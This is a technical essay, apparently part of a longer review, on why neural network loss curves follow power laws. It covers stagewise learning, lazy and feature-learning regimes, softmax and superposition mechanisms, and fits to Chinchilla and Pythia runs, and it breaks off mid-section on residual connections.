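The loss curves of large language models look smooth. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that this is compatible with sudden learning. In their model, a two-layer student network learns to imitate a fixed teacher. The teacher's output is a sum of many neurons, each of which responds to its own direction in the input, and the pth neuron has strength p^−r. The student trains on each random input only once. It makes almost no progress on the pth neuron for a long time, then learns it quickly at a time proportional to p^r, the inverse of the neuron's strength.

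By time t, the student has learned about the first n neurons, where n ∝ t^(1/r). Each missing neuron adds the square of its strength to the squared error, so

L ∝ Σ p^(−2r) over p > n ∝ n^(1−2r) ∝ t^(−(2r−1)/r)

If r is 1, for example, the loss falls as 1/t. Apart from a logarithmic correction, the same sum describes Saxe's linear network if its mode strengths follow a power law, because the time it takes to learn each mode is also inversely proportional to the mode's strength.

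The curve looks smooth because each step removes a smaller share of the remaining loss. With r = 1, learning the first neuron removes 61% of the loss, the tenth about 10% of what is left, and the hundredth about 1%. In the quanta theory, sudden steps also add up to a smooth curve, but that theory assumes skills are discrete, whereas here the suddenness comes from gradient descent on a network whose weights change continuously.

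Not every set of strengths gives a power law. If all the neurons were equally strong, the student would learn them at about the same time and the loss would drop sharply once. Ren and colleagues note that strengths which differ only by constant factors don't spread the learning times enough either. If each strength were half the one before, every step would remove three-quarters of the remaining loss, and the separate drops would stay visible however long training lasted. If the strengths fall too slowly, with r below one half, most of the loss comes from the many weakest neurons, and the total hardly changes until the student learns them.

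A student with m neurons can learn only roughly the m strongest neurons in the teacher, which leaves a loss proportional to m^(1−2r). The model therefore has a scaling law for size as well as for training time. But in this setup the teacher's neurons respond to perpendicular directions, the inputs are pure noise, and the researchers chose strengths that follow a power law. Their proof shows how a large number of sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve, though it doesn't explain why the patterns in text should have strengths that follow a power law.

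### Lazy training and feature learning

Sudden steps aren't necessary for a power law either. In a very wide network, or one with suitably large starting weights, each weight may change so little that the output is almost exactly

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ stands for all the weights, θ₀ for their starting values and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The network then acts like a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f at the start of training. Researchers call this the lazy regime. How such a network learns depends only on its neural tangent kernel,

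K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

which measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. For the training examples, these numbers form the matrix JJᵀ that appears in the proofs that very wide networks can fit their data.

In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the network's internal representation changes during training, and the kernel changes with it. The two-weight network, whose kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, can be in either this regime or the lazy one. Suppose s is 1, a starts at 10 and b starts at 0. The network fits the answer by raising b to about 0.1, so a² + b² goes from 100 to 100.02. The kernel is practically constant, and the error shrinks exponentially without a plateau. If a and b both start at about 0.03 instead, a² + b² grows from 0.002 to 2. The kernel becomes about a thousand times larger, so learning speeds up. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics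 in Deep Linear Networks* distinguishes the regimes by where the network starts. A lazy network starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle, and the reverse is true of a network that learns in stages.

Wide networks can learn features too. According to Simon and colleagues, whether they do depends on how engineers scale the final layer's starting weights as the network gets wider. The limit is lazy if the weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, but if they shrink as one over the width, the hidden layers have to change to produce a useful output.

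Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out the scaling laws of lazy networks. In their model, the kth feature has variance k^−b and accounts for a part of the loss proportional to k^−a. The error on a feature shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its variance, so the network learns the kth feature at a time proportional to k^b. After time t it has learned about t^(1/b) features. The remaining loss is

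L ∝ t^(−(a−1)/b)

As in the spectral theory, N parameters allow only about N features, so the limit from model size is L ∝ N^−(a−1) for all but very easy tasks. This model has no plateaus, and it gives a power law because the features take very different times to learn.

The two exponents determine the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation, C = Nt, between the number of parameters N and the number of training steps t. The best N grows as C^(1/(1+b)) and the best t as C^(b/(1+b)). Bordelon and colleagues used b = 1.25 in simulations, so with ten times the computation, the network should be 2.8 times as large and train for 3.6 times as many steps. This is close to the equal factors of 3.2 that Hoffmann's group recommended for language models, and Bordelon's group considered their rule consistent with small departures from equality in Hoffmann's results. The model also explains why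 averaging the outputs of many small networks is a poor substitute for one large network. Averaging removes random differences between the networks, but it can't add features that all of them are too small to learn.

The group tested the theory on CIFAR-5M, a much larger version of the CIFAR10 image set. They measured exponents of about b = 2.0 and a = 1.15 in a network before training. These imply that the loss of a lazy network falls as C^−0.05, or by 11% for ten times the computation. Networks that the group forced to stay lazy followed this prediction very closely. Ordinary networks of the same design, which learned features, followed the general form of the predicted trade-off but improved substantially faster than the predicted exponent implies.

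### How feature learning changes the exponent

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, try to explain this gap with a model in which the network can adjust the weight it gives to each of its starting features. They call a task hard if β, the exponent with which a lazy network's loss falls over training time, is below 1. In the notation of the earlier model, β is (a − 1)/b. A network could fit a hard task exactly only by putting infinitely large weights on its starting features, so the weights keep growing throughout training.

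As the weights grow, so does the kernel, which speeds up learning. Suppose the loss falls as t^−χ. The group shows that the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), so t steps do as much as t^(2−χ) steps would with a fixed kernel. The lazy formula gives a loss of (t^(2−χ))^−β. For this to agree with the original assumption, the two exponents have to match:

χ = β(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2β/(1 + β)

The exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if β is 0.5, and from 0.1 to 0.18 if β is 0.1, so it nearly doubles on the hardest tasks. On easy tasks, where β is above 1, the weights stop growing and the exponent stays at β, though feature learning can still lower the loss by a constant factor. The exponent for model size doesn't improve in either case, because the network can only reweight the features it started with.

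The exponents from the earlier CIFAR-5M test correspond to β = 0.075. With those exponents, the newer formulas give a compute exponent of 0.05 for a lazy network and 0.072 for one that learns features. Ten times the computation would therefore lower the loss by 11% in the lazy network and 15% in the other. To make the best use of that computation, the lazy network should have 2.2 times the parameters and train for 4.6 times as many steps, while the network that learns features should have 3.0 times the parameters and train for 3.3 times as many steps.

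The group tested the formula for χ on four-layer nonlinear networks that learned functions on a circle. They could set β in advance by changing the function or the activation, and the measured exponents closely matched the predictions for both hard and easy tasks. The formula also worked for a set of a million handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, the loss fell at the predicted rate at first, but later fell faster. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that real networks may build features that are not combinations of their starting ones.

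These results quantify the main weakness of the spectral theories, which is that they treat the spectrum as fixed before training. The difference matters for datasets that are hard in the group's sense, and the group says most real datasets seem to be hard.

### Stages in language models

Since the total loss can be smooth whether or not individual steps are sudden, researchers have to look inside language models for stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five that Hoogland and colleagues found in a transformer trained on text. The model first learned common pairs of tokens and then longer combinations, some with gaps. Next it formed attention heads that look at the previous token, and then induction heads, which help it continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. The researchers detected a fifth stage but did not determine what mainly changed during it.

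To locate the stages, Hoogland's group measured the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same function. Around a minimum of the loss, there is a region of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. If moving a single weight a distance w from its best value adds w² to the loss, the region's width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If it adds w⁴, the loss is flatter near the minimum and λ is 1/4. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights make almost no difference to the loss. Researchers estimate the coefficient in large networks by taking many small random steps around the trained weights and recording the loss.

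*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the estimated coefficient changed at points in training that coincided with recognisable developments in the model. In most cases, however, researchers found the changes after training and matched them to events they already knew about, and no one has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. The coefficient is also defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training usually isn't at one. It may be useful for detecting stages, but it doesn't explain what causes them or when they will come.

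Experiments on artificial languages have found the stages in different orders. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers first used pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols, with only their early layers active. They picked up the deeper structure later, and the middle layers came to represent the most abstract information. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found the opposite order in transformers trained on a synthetic grammar, which learned the most abstract, global statistics first, overgeneralised from them, and learned local dependencies later.

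Both orders could fit the rule that networks learn the strongest patterns first. In the example with the salmon and the canary, the broadest distinction was also the strongest, and the network overgeneralised until it learned the finer one. In another language, the strongest patterns might be between neighbouring symbols. But testing the rule would require measuring the strength of each pattern before training. Otherwise the rule fits any order, because whatever the network learned first can be called the strongest pattern.

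### Are the solvable models too simple?

These models are much simpler than a large language model. They usually have two layers, use the squared error and learn by plain gradient descent from carefully chosen starting weights. Simon and colleagues defend them by comparing them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems that gave physicists ideas about much more complicated ones. They concede that lazy models leave out feature learning, that each solvable nonlinear model captures only "a slice" of what happens in training, and that no general framework connects the nonlinear models. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, takes place close to the lazy regime, so lazy models may describe part of real practice.

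The comparison with physics would be more convincing if the models had made similarly accurate predictions about language. So far, Bordelon's formula has correctly predicted exponents for functions on a circle and for handwritten digits, but it was partly wrong for more complicated images. The studies of language models found something like stagewise learning, but they did not test the formulas for when each stage should occur.

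If a network learns many things at widely different times, their contributions to the loss can add up to a power law whether it learns each one suddenly or gradually. The sum depends on when the network learns each thing and how much that thing contributes, not on the particular network. This result therefore depends less on the simplifications than the formulas for the learning times, which are much less secure. Most language models train with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In the two-weight example, an idealised version of Adam that moved every weight at the same fixed speed would learn the weak mode first, finishing a mode of strength 0.1 in about a third of the time it took for a mode of strength 1. Each weight in a real network contributes to many modes, so this calculation doesn't show what Adam does in a transformer, but it does show that the order of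 learning can depend on the optimiser.

Language models also minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. A network can reach zero squared error on a predictable answer with finite weights, but zero cross-entropy requires giving the right token a probability of exactly one, which a softmax cannot do with finite scores. The loss on a perfectly predictable token therefore keeps shrinking without reaching zero, and none of these models accounts for that.

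## Power laws produced by the network itself

Some theories attribute the power law in the loss to a power law in the text. Rival theories hold that the loss would follow a power law even without one in the text, because of the transformer's softmax functions, the limited width of its vectors and the way its layers add up. If they are right, a different dataset would change the coefficients in the scaling law but leave the exponents almost the same.

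### Random walks with no power law

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a scaling law requires a power law in the data. They built a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, in which every pair of nodes was equally likely to be linked (an Erdős–Rényi graph). They then generated random walks on the graph, moving at each step to a neighbour of the current node chosen uniformly at random, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node, with each node as a token. Nothing in these sequences follows a power law. Nodes have about 13 neighbours on average, and none has many more, so all tokens are roughly equally common. The influence of earlier steps decays exponentially.

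The loss still followed a power law. The reducible loss fell with a mean exponent of 1.03 as the number of parameters grew with data held fixed, and with a mean exponent of 0.75 as the amount of data grew with parameters held fixed. The subscripts in the paper name the quantity held fixed, so α_D is the exponent for model size and β_N is the exponent for data. Power laws fit better than exponential curves, with a mean squared error about 7 times lower for model size and about 24 times lower for data.

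The power law in data is less surprising than it looks, because the task amounts to learning a table of probabilities, which a program could do by counting. The program's only errors would come from random sampling, so its loss would approach the floor as 1/D, just as in Bahri's results for networks of fixed size. In a million steps, each of the roughly 107,000 possible moves would appear about nine times, and the program's loss would be roughly 0.05 nats above the floor. The transformers improved more slowly with data than counting would, with an exponent of 0.75. The group does not explain either exponent.

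It also gradually made the data more like language. The simplest of these datasets reproduces only how often one token follows another in English web pages. The next two consist of text generated by small transformers.

| Training data | Size exponent, data fixed | Data exponent, size fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph with about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph with about 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
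| Token pairs from English text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| English web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These results show that a scaling law doesn't require a power law in the data. But the exponent for model size isn't fixed, since it is half as large for real English as for token pairs. The measured exponents also depend on the range of sizes included in the fit, and the results for random graphs depended on a careful search for good learning rates. Barkeshli's group suspects that small models could often represent a better solution than the one training finds. If so, choosing the best possible training algorithm separately for each size might remove the power law in size.

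### Why a softmax learns slowly

Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore at MIT, with co-authors, have proposed mechanisms that would determine the exponents. For training time, *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) derives an exponent of 1/3 from the softmax function and the cross-entropy loss.

A softmax gives a token a probability close to one only if its score is far above all the others. Suppose training has found the right direction for the weights, and only their overall scale K still has to grow. Suppose also that only two tokens are plausible at each position, and that the right one's score is higher by Kg, where g is the gap when K is 1. The loss at that position is then ln(1 + e^(−Kg)).

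If every position had the same gap, the loss would soon be close to e^(−Kg). Gradient descent would increase K at the rate

dK/dτ = g e^(−Kg), which gives e^(Kg) ≈ g²τ and L ≈ 1/(g²τ)

where τ is training time. The loss would fall as 1/τ.

Real gaps vary, and some positions are nearly ties. If the gaps are spread evenly near zero with density ρ, the average loss is

L = ∫ ρ ln(1 + e^(−Kg)) dg = (π²/12) ρ/K

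Positions with a gap much larger than 1/K already have almost no loss. Only the near ties still matter, and their share of the text shrinks as 1/K. The slope of the loss shrinks faster, as 1/K², so

dK/dτ ∝ 1/K², which gives K ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

To halve the loss, training has to double K. The slope falls to a quarter as K doubles, so this takes eight times as much training, compared with twice as much if all the gaps were equal.

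Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps. When a model reads its text once, this sum is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the same argument predicts a data exponent of 1/3. The argument assumes only that the right distributions for the text are peaked, with most of the probability on a few tokens, and that near ties occur. Physicists call an exponent universal if it doesn't depend on the details of a system. In Barkeshli's experiment, two nodes are either linked or not, so the random walks lack near ties of this kind and there is no reason to expect an exponent of 1/3.

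Liu and colleagues tested the argument on a one-layer network that learned to imitate a fixed teacher with 128 possible outputs. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the teacher's output distributions were nearly flat, but followed a power law with an exponent close to 1/3 when they were sharply peaked. The exponent stayed close to 1/3 when they gave the inputs a power-law structure, added layers, or trained a network on handwritten digits.

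*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) derives the same exponent for a similar one-layer network, but includes the noise from random batches. This noise keeps the weights from settling in exactly the right direction, so the network keeps misclassifying some near ties. At a constant learning rate, the share of misclassified inputs also falls with an exponent of 1/3. If the learning rate instead falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, the exponent for misclassification rises to 0.42 and the exponent for the loss drops to 0.17.

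The power law holds only while K is large but still well below the scale of the target distribution, and this restriction matters for language. If the right answer is itself uncertain, K eventually reaches its target and the last part of the loss vanishes exponentially. Liu's group estimated how peaked text is from Chinchilla's loss floor of 1.69 nats. Normally distributed scores with that much uncertainty would have a standard deviation of about 6.9, and the peaked regime starts at about 4.6, which leaves very little room for the power law. The real gap may be wider, because the floor is only an upper limit on the uncertainty and a language model's scores are not normally distributed, but the estimate doesn't establish that text is peaked enough. When Kühn and colleagues used real image labels, the error reached a floor before any clear power law appeared.

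### From the output to attention

The best evidence from language models comes from Pythia, whose developers published copies of each model from many points in training. Liu and colleagues measured the loss of these copies and fitted a power law in τ with a separate floor for each model. The exponents were close to 1/3, and the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincided after they subtracted the floors.

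One result did not fit the derivation, which implies that the output scores should keep growing as long as the loss falls. In Pythia they grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped, while the loss kept falling as before. The group suggested that the weights were still changing direction and that this might give the same exponent, though it had no derivation for this case. Changing direction had given the same exponent in a toy network with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

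*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, September 2026) proposed a different explanation. A transformer has a softmax in every attention head as well as at the output. A head that must pick out one earlier token from hundreds needs very unequal weights, so its scores must also become large. In a toy network with one softmax in the middle and one at the end, the loss fell with an exponent of 1/3 if either had to learn peaked distributions. The group also proved that the extra loss falls as 1/K for almost any reasonable measure of error, if near ties occur. This explains how a softmax in the middle of a network can have the same effect as one at the output.

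In the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, the scores in some attention heads were still growing at roughly τ^(1/3) late in training, but the output scores were not. The group then trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to match the output scores of a fully trained copy, using squared error, which removes the output softmax from the training objective. The output scores soon settled, but some attention scores kept growing, and the end of the loss curve still had an exponent close to 1/3.

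This experiment is stronger evidence than a curve fit because it removes one suspected cause and checks whether the effect remains. It rules out the output softmax as the only cause. It doesn't show that attention is the cause, since the growing scores might only accompany the slow decline in loss, and it used only one small model. The group first read the Pythia curves as evidence for a bottleneck at the output and now reads them as evidence for one in attention, which shows how little a loss curve alone can tell us about its cause.

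### More features than dimensions

The softmax argument leaves out the effect of model size. Liu's group attributes part of that effect to the network's width, the number of entries in the vectors that pass through it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. One feature might stand for text in French, another for a bracket that is still open. A space with m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than m features by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition.

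Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 2022 with a toy model that compresses n feature values x into m numbers h and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx and x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Suppose there are three features in two dimensions, and b is zero. The directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, the three recovered values before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the model recovers the input exactly. If two features have the value 1, the values before the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the model recovers only half of each feature. The model could instead give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third, but then it would lose the third feature every time it occurs. Superposition is better when features are rare,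 because two of them seldom occur together.

With many dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Take two random directions in m dimensions and rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them. The squared entries of the second add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the squared overlap is 1/m on average. A clever arrangement hardly improves on this. For n directions of length 1, the mean squared overlap is at least

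(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. If the extra loss is proportional to the squared overlaps, it also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) presents a toy model that produces both kinds of scaling law. With weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features. The loss then depends on how often the missing features occur, and it follows a power law if their frequencies do, much as in the quanta theory. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature with some overlap, and the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. The researchers found strong superposition in four families of open language models and judged that the models' losses matched the toy model.

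Liu adds in a 2026 blog post, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, that the average overlap between token embeddings keeps shrinking in wider models, with no sign of levelling off. A vocabulary has a known size, but nobody knows how many features a language model needs internally, and tools for finding them, such as sparse autoencoders, do not give a definite count. The number matters because the formula for overlaps reaches zero when the width m equals the number of features n, so the 1/m law must break down by that point.

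Barkeshli's experiments on English allow a rough independent check. In one set of two-layer networks, the width rose from 64 to 2,048, which increased the number of parameters, including the embedding, about 61-fold. If the size part of the loss were inversely proportional to width, it would shrink 32-fold, and the size exponent would be about 0.84. The measured mean exponent was 0.35, which corresponds to a fourfold reduction. The law clearly doesn't hold over that whole range, but this doesn't refute it, because the narrowest networks are probably too small for it to apply.

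### Averaging over layers

Depth would contribute to the size law in another way. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), most layers in language models make similar small changes to the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs. The paper also reports that the loss falls roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. The proposed explanation is that the layers' errors average out. If each layer makes 1/ℓ of the total change and has its own independent error, the variance of the combined error is 1/ℓ of what it would be if one layer made the whole change. For small errors, the extra loss is proportional to this variance, so it also falls as 1/ℓ.

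Other uses of depth would give different laws. If the layers approximated a smooth path in short successive steps, the group's toy network predicts a loss proportional to ℓ^(−3). If each layer built a new level of abstraction on the one before, the loss could fall exponentially, by Liu's most optimistic estimate. A fit to the Chinchilla runs that left the exponent free gave 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth, which is consistent with averaging and far from 3.

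Some experiments on trained models also suggest that layers do similar work. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues found they could remove up to half the layers from several open language models before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. But layers can't all do the same job, because an induction head, for example, depends on a head in an earlier layer that looks at the previous token. In a weaker version of the inverse-depth paper's claim, layers form groups with different roles, and averaging takes place within each group. Adding layers then makes the groups larger, so the loss still falls as 1/ℓ.

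The paper acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same law, and it doesn't explain why training makes the layers similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, published in October 2026, looks for the cause of that similarity in the nonlinearity of attention. It also cites earlier work on simplified, linear attention, where the power law in depth came from a power law in the data. The two families of theories therefore offer competing explanations for scaling with depth as well.

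Averaging can also happen across a network's width. In 2023 Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark trained small networks on a function of one variable and measured a size exponent of about 1, where the manifold theory predicts 4. Their explanation, lottery-ticket ensembling, is that a wide network contains several subnetworks that each solve the task, and that averaging their outputs makes the variance inversely proportional to the number of subnetworks.

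### One formula for the loss

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the three mechanisms by adding their contributions to the loss:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

L₀ is the irreducible loss. The c's are coefficients that may depend on the data, the architecture and the optimiser.

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so making it 1% wider and 2% shallower leaves N unchanged. At the best shape, such a change makes no difference to the loss, which means that c_m/m is twice c_ℓ/ℓ. Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion. N then grows as the cube of either, and the width and depth terms together fall as N^(−1/3). Replacing training time with data gives

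L = c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3) + L₀

For a fixed amount of computation, C ≈ 6ND, the loss is lowest when the size and data terms are equal. Parameters (N) and data (D) then both grow as the square root of C, as Hoffmann's group recommended, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Using ten times the computation lowers the reducible loss by 32%, and halving it takes 64 times the computation.

The formula also explains why shape seemed not to matter in Kaplan's experiments. With coefficients fitted to the Chinchilla runs, the best network is about 64 times as wide as it is deep, but any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5% above its minimum. For Chinchilla, assuming the best shape, the fitted formula gives a size term of 0.08, a data term of 0.10 and a floor of 1.79. The total of 1.96 lies between the predictions of the two earlier fits.

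### How good are the fits?

Liu and Gore compared their formula with Pythia, the Chinchilla losses that Besiroglu's group recovered, and a third set of runs called Farseer. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor, so a good fit doesn't establish that these exponents are the best ones. The table gives the results when the exponents were free to vary.

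| Runs and source of fit | Width | Depth | Size | Time or data | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| Pythia, Liu and Gore | | | | 0.31 to 0.37 | 4 of 8 models |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 235 of 245 |
| Chinchilla, Liu's blog post | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | | 0.30 ± 0.01 | about 200 |
| Farseer, Liu and Gore | | | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 324 of 404 |

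All the values are near the predictions, but several differ from them by more than the stated errors. The size exponent for Farseer is about three standard errors too low, and the first width exponent for Chinchilla is about two. The two Chinchilla fits use the same experiments but leave out different runs, which makes their data exponents differ by four times the stated error.

Liu and Gore left some runs out because they expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models. But they chose how many to drop to minimize the errors in the fitted coefficients with the exponents fixed, which tends to keep the runs that agree with the formula. For Farseer, this removed a fifth of the data.

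The width and depth laws have less support than the one for training time. For Pythia, the estimates of the width coefficient, the depth coefficient and the floor come from six models. The Farseer networks all have the same ratio of width to depth, so the effect of width can't be separated from the effect of depth. Most developers choose similar shapes, so ordinary collections of models contain little information about what each dimension contributes.

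Barkeshli and colleagues found mixed evidence for the predicted exponents in the Chinchilla data. When they fitted the effect of data separately for each model size, the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they discarded two outliers. This doesn't look like a fixed value of 1/3. But when they fitted the losses with a small neural network instead of an assumed formula, they found an exponent of 0.16 for computation, very close to the predicted 1/6.

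Liu and Gore conclude that researchers should now study the coefficients, because these determine the best model shape and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. They cite evidence that Muon, a newer optimiser, speeds up training by a constant factor and leaves the exponent about the same. But the coefficients are not yet known precisely enough to determine the ratio, which equals (c_D/c_N)³, because cubing magnifies small errors. Fitting the Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width and depth gives 36 tokens per parameter, while fitting the same runs with a single term for size gives 24.

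### Which family fits language models?

The clearest numerical disagreement is over the data exponent. Cagnetta's group derived exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 from the statistics of two text collections, well below the 1/3 that the softmax argument predicts. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right, with the exponent depending on the data early in training, when the model's output distributions are fairly flat, and on the softmax later, when they become peaked.

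If the data and the softmax both contribute to the loss, the contribution with the smaller exponent should dominate late in training because it declines more slowly. This is the reverse of what Liu and Gore suggest. Suppose the two contributions start out equal. After a thousandfold increase in data, the one with an exponent of 1/3 has shrunk to 10% of its starting value, but the one with an exponent of 0.15 is still at about 35%. Their proposal works only if the limit set by language statistics weakens or ends at some point. That might happen if, for instance, the model's usable context reached its maximum length, but they don't derive such a change.

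Liu and colleagues point out that Cagnetta's fits leave out the floor, so the two numbers may also conflict less than they appear to. Doubling an exponent of 0.15 would be enough to bring it close to 1/3, but a correction that large would also change the text measurements behind the prediction.

Kühn and colleagues offer a more careful way to combine the families. In their model, a network learns many subtasks, and the kth most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−ν). The error on each subtask falls with an exponent of 1/3 in training time. For the total error, the exponent is whichever is smaller:

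1/3 or 1 − 1/ν

With ν = 1 + α, the second value is α/(1 + α), which equals the data exponent in the quanta theory. When rare subtasks matter enough, the network keeps encountering new ones throughout training, which hides the 1/3 exponent. If the network can represent only the common subtasks, it keeps improving on those later in training, and its total error approaches a floor as a power law with exponent 1/3. The group suggests that this may describe the Pythia models, each of which has a fixed size and trains for a long time. If so, the Pythia fits could show 1/3 even if scaling up both the models and the data would not.

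The theories also have different implications for what developers can do when they run out of new text. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps limits the loss more than the amount of unique text does, and that developers may be able to continue by reusing data. Muennighoff's experiments support reusing data for only about four passes, so the number of steps can't be the only limit.

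### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would keep the network the same and change the data. Researchers could generate artificial text from many separate skills and set their frequencies in advance. They would also know its entropy exactly, so they would not have to estimate the floor. The text would need peaked next-token distributions and some near ties, as the softmax argument requires. Each run would use a constant learning rate, read its text once, and use a network large enough that size did not limit it. The predicted data exponents would then be:

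| Frequency of the kth skill | Quanta theory | Fixed exponents | Kühn's combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−1.2) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| k^(−1.5) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| k^(−2) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first and last rows together would distinguish all three theories. Measuring each skill separately would be another test, since Kühn's combination predicts an exponent of 1/3 for every skill even when the total falls more slowly.

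Existing experiments are close to this test but don't settle the question. Liu's one-layer network kept its exponent of 1/3 when the data had a power-law structure, but it was a toy model. Barkeshli's transformers are more realistic, and their data exponent changed only from 0.55 on token pairs to 0.41 on real English. That is fairly stable, as a universal exponent should be, but both values are above 1/3. The data also changed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of frequencies.

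Researchers could also keep the data the same and change the network. If concentrated attention is the bottleneck, a design that lets attention heads work with less extreme scores should make the loss fall with a larger exponent. If the design only lowered the whole loss curve by a constant factor, that would count against the explanation.

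## What has to hold for a larger training run to succeed

Scaling laws describe the best training runs, not typical ones. To draw a curve, researchers train many networks, tune their settings, and keep the runs with the lowest loss for the computation used. A larger network with poor settings can do worse than a smaller one, or fail to train at all, which helps explain why, for decades, enlarging networks did not reliably work. Even a widely used recipe can be improved a lot. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) changed only the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, and the model reached the same loss up to twice as fast.

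In practitioners' experience, a larger training run succeeds only if five conditions hold at once: the network can't satisfy its objective through shortcuts, the data has learnable detail at every level, the architecture carries signals at any size, the optimiser stays stable, and the infrastructure is adequate. The list isn't derived from a theory, but there is experimental evidence for each item.

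### The objective and the data

A network can satisfy some objectives without learning anything useful. The image network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels memorised them, and a larger one could not have improved on its perfect training score. Next-token prediction on text that the model reads only once is much harder to satisfy. Suppose one word follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A model scored only on its best guess gets the highest possible score if it gives the first word more than half the probability. With cross-entropy, the average loss is lowest only when all the probabilities are right. It is 0.61 nats if the model gives the two words 70% and 30%, but 1.39 if it gives them 99% and 1%.

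If a programming mistake gives the network access to the next token, even indirectly, the easiest way to lower the loss is to copy that token rather than learn to predict it. A subtle leak may be harmless in a small network that can't exploit it and then ruin the training of a large one.

The data must also contain enough to learn. In the model that Maloney and colleagues solved, the loss can plateau once the network has more features than the data has dimensions. Ordinary web text seems to meet this condition without much care. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who compared web datasets in 2024 and found most of the older ones within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. The same researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own filtered dataset, so selection can still matter.

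### Carrying a signal through many layers

The gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight. To compute it for an early layer, the training program works backwards from the output and multiplies by the slope of every layer in between. If each of 100 layers multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of it reaches the first layer, which then hardly learns. A factor of 1.1 per layer instead makes the gradient about 14,000 times larger, and a single step can wreck the weights. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. Many early networks used the sigmoid function, whose slope is never more than 1/4, so ten sigmoids in a row shrink the gradient at least a millionfold unless large weights compensate.

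Well-chosen starting weights help keep the signal about the same size from layer to layer. This works if each unit's weights are independent with variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs the unit adds up. But this holds only at the start, because training changes the weights.

In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an image network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its training images. Overfitting could not explain this. They then added residual connections, so that each block of layers adds its output to its input:

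h_next = h + f(h)

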